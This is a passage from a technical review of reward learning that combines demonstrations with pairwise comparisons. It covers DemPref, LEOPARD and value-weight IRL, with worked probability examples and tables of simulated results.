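The formula omits Z, the sum over all possible trajectories that maximum entropy IRL divides by. Because Z changes with the weights, omitting it can bias the result. Suppose every route across the rover's yard passes through one muddy gate, and the demonstration contains three sunny cells and that muddy one. The formula then gives the highest probability to weights in the proportion (3, 1), which reward mud only because the rover couldn't avoid it. Dividing by Z would cancel the mud's effect, since every route includes it.

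Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn the reward weights. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, their method, DemPref, was as accurate as a method using comparisons alone was after 30 comparisons in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar lander and 20 in a robot reaching task. They measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

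In the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better results than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the demonstrations in that task. Under their formula, three similar demonstrations also triple the exponent, so the learner becomes more confident in the error they share.

A variant called Iterated Correction keeps the demonstration as one of the options in each question and replaces it whenever the person prefers a new trajectory. This variant helped more when the demonstration was poor. Palan and colleagues also found that ranking three trajectories was as informative as picking the best of five.

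Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used both methods, Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred that system (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find DemPref easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

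In this study, the same people used both systems on the same physical robot, although DemPref used a demonstration as well as comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback so that a simulated person would do about equally well with both systems. The difference in results therefore probably came from the real participants, many of whom struggled to steer the arm by keyboard.

IRL also put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot in the test than in training, some IRL robots didn't try to reach the goal. If IRL used the same formula for demonstrations, the missing Z may have contributed, because without it the formula gives credit for distance from the block on every run.

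*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) later describes DemPref's demonstrations as informative but imprecise. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents a theorem that it is most efficient to use demonstrations first, then actively chosen comparisons. This fits Larian and colleagues' finding that a single optimal demonstration removes most of the ambiguity.

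### A demonstration as a partial ordering

When a learner trains on demonstrations and then on comparisons, the later training may erase what it learned from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) instead fits one reward to all the feedback at once. (The first author is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown who worked on T-REX.) The method is called LEOPARD, for Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations.

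LEOPARD turns each piece of feedback into a partial ordering, a list of which trajectories are better than which that may leave some pairs undecided. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far and everything it does later. A bad demonstration ranks below it all. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, those rankings join the same ordering, and each comparison of two clips forms a small ordering of its own. The probability of an ordering is

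$$P=\prod_i \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+\sum_{\tau_k<\tau_i}e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

where the sum covers every trajectory ranked below τᵢ. Each trajectory in turn has to win a contest against everything below it. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the rover has driven route C by itself, and a person has demonstrated A and B and ranked A above B. With β = 1 and the true returns of 4, 2 and 1, the calculation is:

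- A competes with B and C and wins with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 0.84.
- B competes with C and wins with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73.
- C has nothing below it and contributes a factor of 1.

The ordering has a probability of 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62. If a judge separately prefers one of the rover's clips to another, we multiply this probability by the Bradley–Terry probability of that comparison. LEOPARD repeatedly collects comparisons, fits the reward to all the feedback, and trains the agent. It also penalises sudden changes in reward from one step to the next.

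Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that the reward orders every related pair correctly if the total loss is below log 2 (about 0.69). This guarantee rarely applies with noisy comparisons. For a Bradley–Terry judge and two clips whose returns differ by 1, even the true reward has an expected loss of 0.58, so two such comparisons exceed the limit on average.

### Two simpler formulas that fail

There are two more obvious ways to express that demonstrations are better than the agent's behaviour. One pools all the trajectories and calculates the probability that the best one is a demonstration. The other compares the average return of the demonstrations with that of the agent's trajectories. Both would need a separate factor for the ranking of A over B.

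Suppose the learned returns are 10 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. This reward wrongly ranks the demonstrated route B below the rover's own route C. The pooled formula still gives the feedback a probability above 0.999, because A's high return is enough on its own. The averaging formula gives 0.95, because the demonstrations' average return is 5, compared with 2 for C. LEOPARD gives only 0.12, because B must beat C on its own and has a lower return.

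The error matters if the rover can learn A only by first learning something like B. The faulty reward is lower for B than for C, so the rover stays with C. Brown, Ek and Mullins admit that their version of this example is a little contrived.

Another flaw of the pooled formula is that it pushes a demonstration's return up more strongly the higher that return already is. Suppose A and B are demonstrated but not ranked, and a new network happens to give B a return of 1 and the other two routes 0. The pooled formula then pushes B's return up 2.7 times as strongly as A's, so the network's initial mistake grows. LEOPARD's formula pushes B's return up only about half as strongly as A's, so the gap can shrink.

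However, LEOPARD shares a weakness with Ibarz and colleagues' margin loss. If the demonstration is route B and the rover later learns the better route A, LEOPARD still ranks B above A. Lowering the reward for A then improves the fit, which discourages the rover from outperforming the demonstration. Comparisons of A with the rover's other runs would tend to raise the reward for A.

### Four tasks under one protocol

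Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks. In Half Cheetah and Ant, a robot learns to run. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft, and in Cliff Walking, it has to reach a goal on a small grid with a cliff beside the path. Programs that knew the true reward supplied the feedback. The comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

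The researchers set the budgets by finding how many comparisons, or how many demonstrations, LEOPARD needed to do moderately well on each task. The mixture received half of each amount. The main alternative was DeepIRL, a version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network as the reward. The table shows average true returns, with standard errors over 16 seeds in brackets, and uses DeepIRL's best setting for each task.

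| Feedback and method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, LEOPARD | 4,960 (574) | −252 (2) | −163 (20) | 1,510 (491) |
| Demonstrations, DeepIRL | 1,790 (162) | 849 (102) | −159 (18) | 1,780 (399) |
| Ranked demonstrations, LEOPARD | 5,020 (555) | 580 (199) | −34 (26) | 3,000 (390) |
| Half of each, LEOPARD | 5,650 (386) | 670 (116) | −140 (50) | 2,630 (322) |
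| Half of each, DeepIRL then comparisons | 1,540 (374) | 1 (163) | −1,720 (548) | −766 (216) |

The top two rows give the closest comparison of the two approaches in this literature, and neither is better overall. Training on comparisons produced a far better policy on Half Cheetah, IRL did far better on Cliff Walking, and the differences on the other two tasks are within the noise. On Cliff Walking, each step away from the goal costs 1 point and a run lasts 250 steps. A return of −252 therefore suggests that agents trained on comparisons learned to avoid the cliff but almost never reached the goal.

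Ranked demonstrations were the strongest single source. With LEOPARD, they clearly outperformed comparisons on three tasks and tied with them on Half Cheetah. LEOPARD with ranked demonstrations also outperformed DeepIRL on every task except Cliff Walking. LEOPARD used the demonstrations' ranking and DeepIRL did not, but LEOPARD also used a different loss and a different rule for stopping training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage over DeepIRL came from the ranking.

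Mixing the two kinds of feedback made little difference to LEOPARD. Its average was higher than with ranked demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on the other two, and every difference was under two standard errors. The traditional sequence of IRL followed by comparisons had a lower average on every task than DeepIRL with the full number of demonstrations. How a method combined the feedback therefore mattered more in these experiments than whether it had both kinds.

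Combining good and bad demonstrations gave the highest return on Cliff Walking (883) but the lowest on Ant (754). The bad demonstrations replaced some of the good ones, so the Ant result doesn't show that adding bad demonstrations while keeping all the good ones would do harm.

Neither comparisons nor DeepIRL was clearly more stable across the 16 seeds. On Half Cheetah, the standard deviation (four times the standard error) was about 2,300 for comparisons and 650 for DeepIRL, but as a share of the average return the two were much closer, at 46% and 36%. On Ant, returns varied somewhat more with comparisons than with DeepIRL, and on Lunar Lander the variation was nearly equal.

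The Cliff Walking results look more stable than they were because Brown, Ek and Mullins excluded seeds with extremely low returns during training. Of the 16 seeds, they dropped three for LEOPARD with ranked demonstrations, two for its mixture, and seven for the setting of DeepIRL followed by comparisons shown in the table. They dropped none for DeepIRL or comparisons alone.

The results measure accuracy only by the trained policy's return, so they don't show how well the learned rewards order new trajectories or whether those rewards still work after the environment changes. The feedback was also unusually clean, because the demonstrations were ranked without errors and the comparisons exactly followed the model LEOPARD assumes. The researchers matched budgets by LEOPARD's performance rather than by human effort, so the table doesn't show which kind of feedback makes better use of a person's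 time.

### Comparisons for the features, demonstrations for the weights

The two methods can also be combined by using each to learn a different part of the reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wanted to learn how agents weigh values such as efficiency and sustainability. They used comparisons to learn a separate reward for each value, then maximum entropy IRL to learn the weight an agent gives each one. They chose comparisons for the separate rewards because an agent's best choice doesn't show how it would rank the alternatives, a problem Castro and colleagues also described.

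They tested the method on two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving people whatever the consequences. In the other, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Accuracy is the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the learned reward puts in the same order as the true reward, treating near-equal returns as ties.

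| Simulation | Separate rewards combined with the true weights | Separate rewards combined with the weights from IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 98.7–99.5% | 99.2–99.6% |
| Shanghai routes | 100% | 95.0–99.8% |

IRL therefore ranked even poor trajectories accurately, although it was trained only on the agents' behavior. The task was easy because the comparisons had already supplied the separate rewards, which left only two or three weights to learn.

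IRL recovered the firefighter's weights almost exactly, estimating (0.201, 0.800), for example, when the true weights were (0.2, 0.8). The firefighter sometimes took worse actions, with probabilities that depended on how good each action was, so its behaviour revealed how it weighted each value. The drivers always took their best route. One driver gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but IRL estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. IRL's accuracy was lowest for this driver, at 95.0%.

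The high accuracies depend on detailed and plentiful data. Each comparison included the exact Bradley–Terry probability, which shows how much two returns differ as well as which is higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that four well-chosen trajectories compared in this way are enough to determine the weights of a linear reward with three features. They used 7,000 comparisons for the Shanghai routes and 10,000 for the firefighter.

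IRL also had the advantage of using the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. Real people would give rougher comparisons, might disagree about what a value means, and would act for reasons other than the listed values. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how well the results would carry over to real data.

### The usual order for language models

Brown, Ek and Mullins note that developers of language models often use demonstrations first and rankings afterwards. The developers begin with behavioural cloning, training the model to reproduce example answers. They then use people's comparisons of answers, either to fit a reward for PPO or to adjust the model directly with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns no separate reward. The Atari work used a similar order, with imitation giving the judge better play to compare.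 With language models, however, the demonstrations usually train only the policy, so success with this sequence is no evidence about IRL, unlike Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, which learned a reward from demonstrations. To measure what each stage contributes, developers would have to train copies of the same model on demonstrations alone, comparisons alone and both, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their Atari agents.
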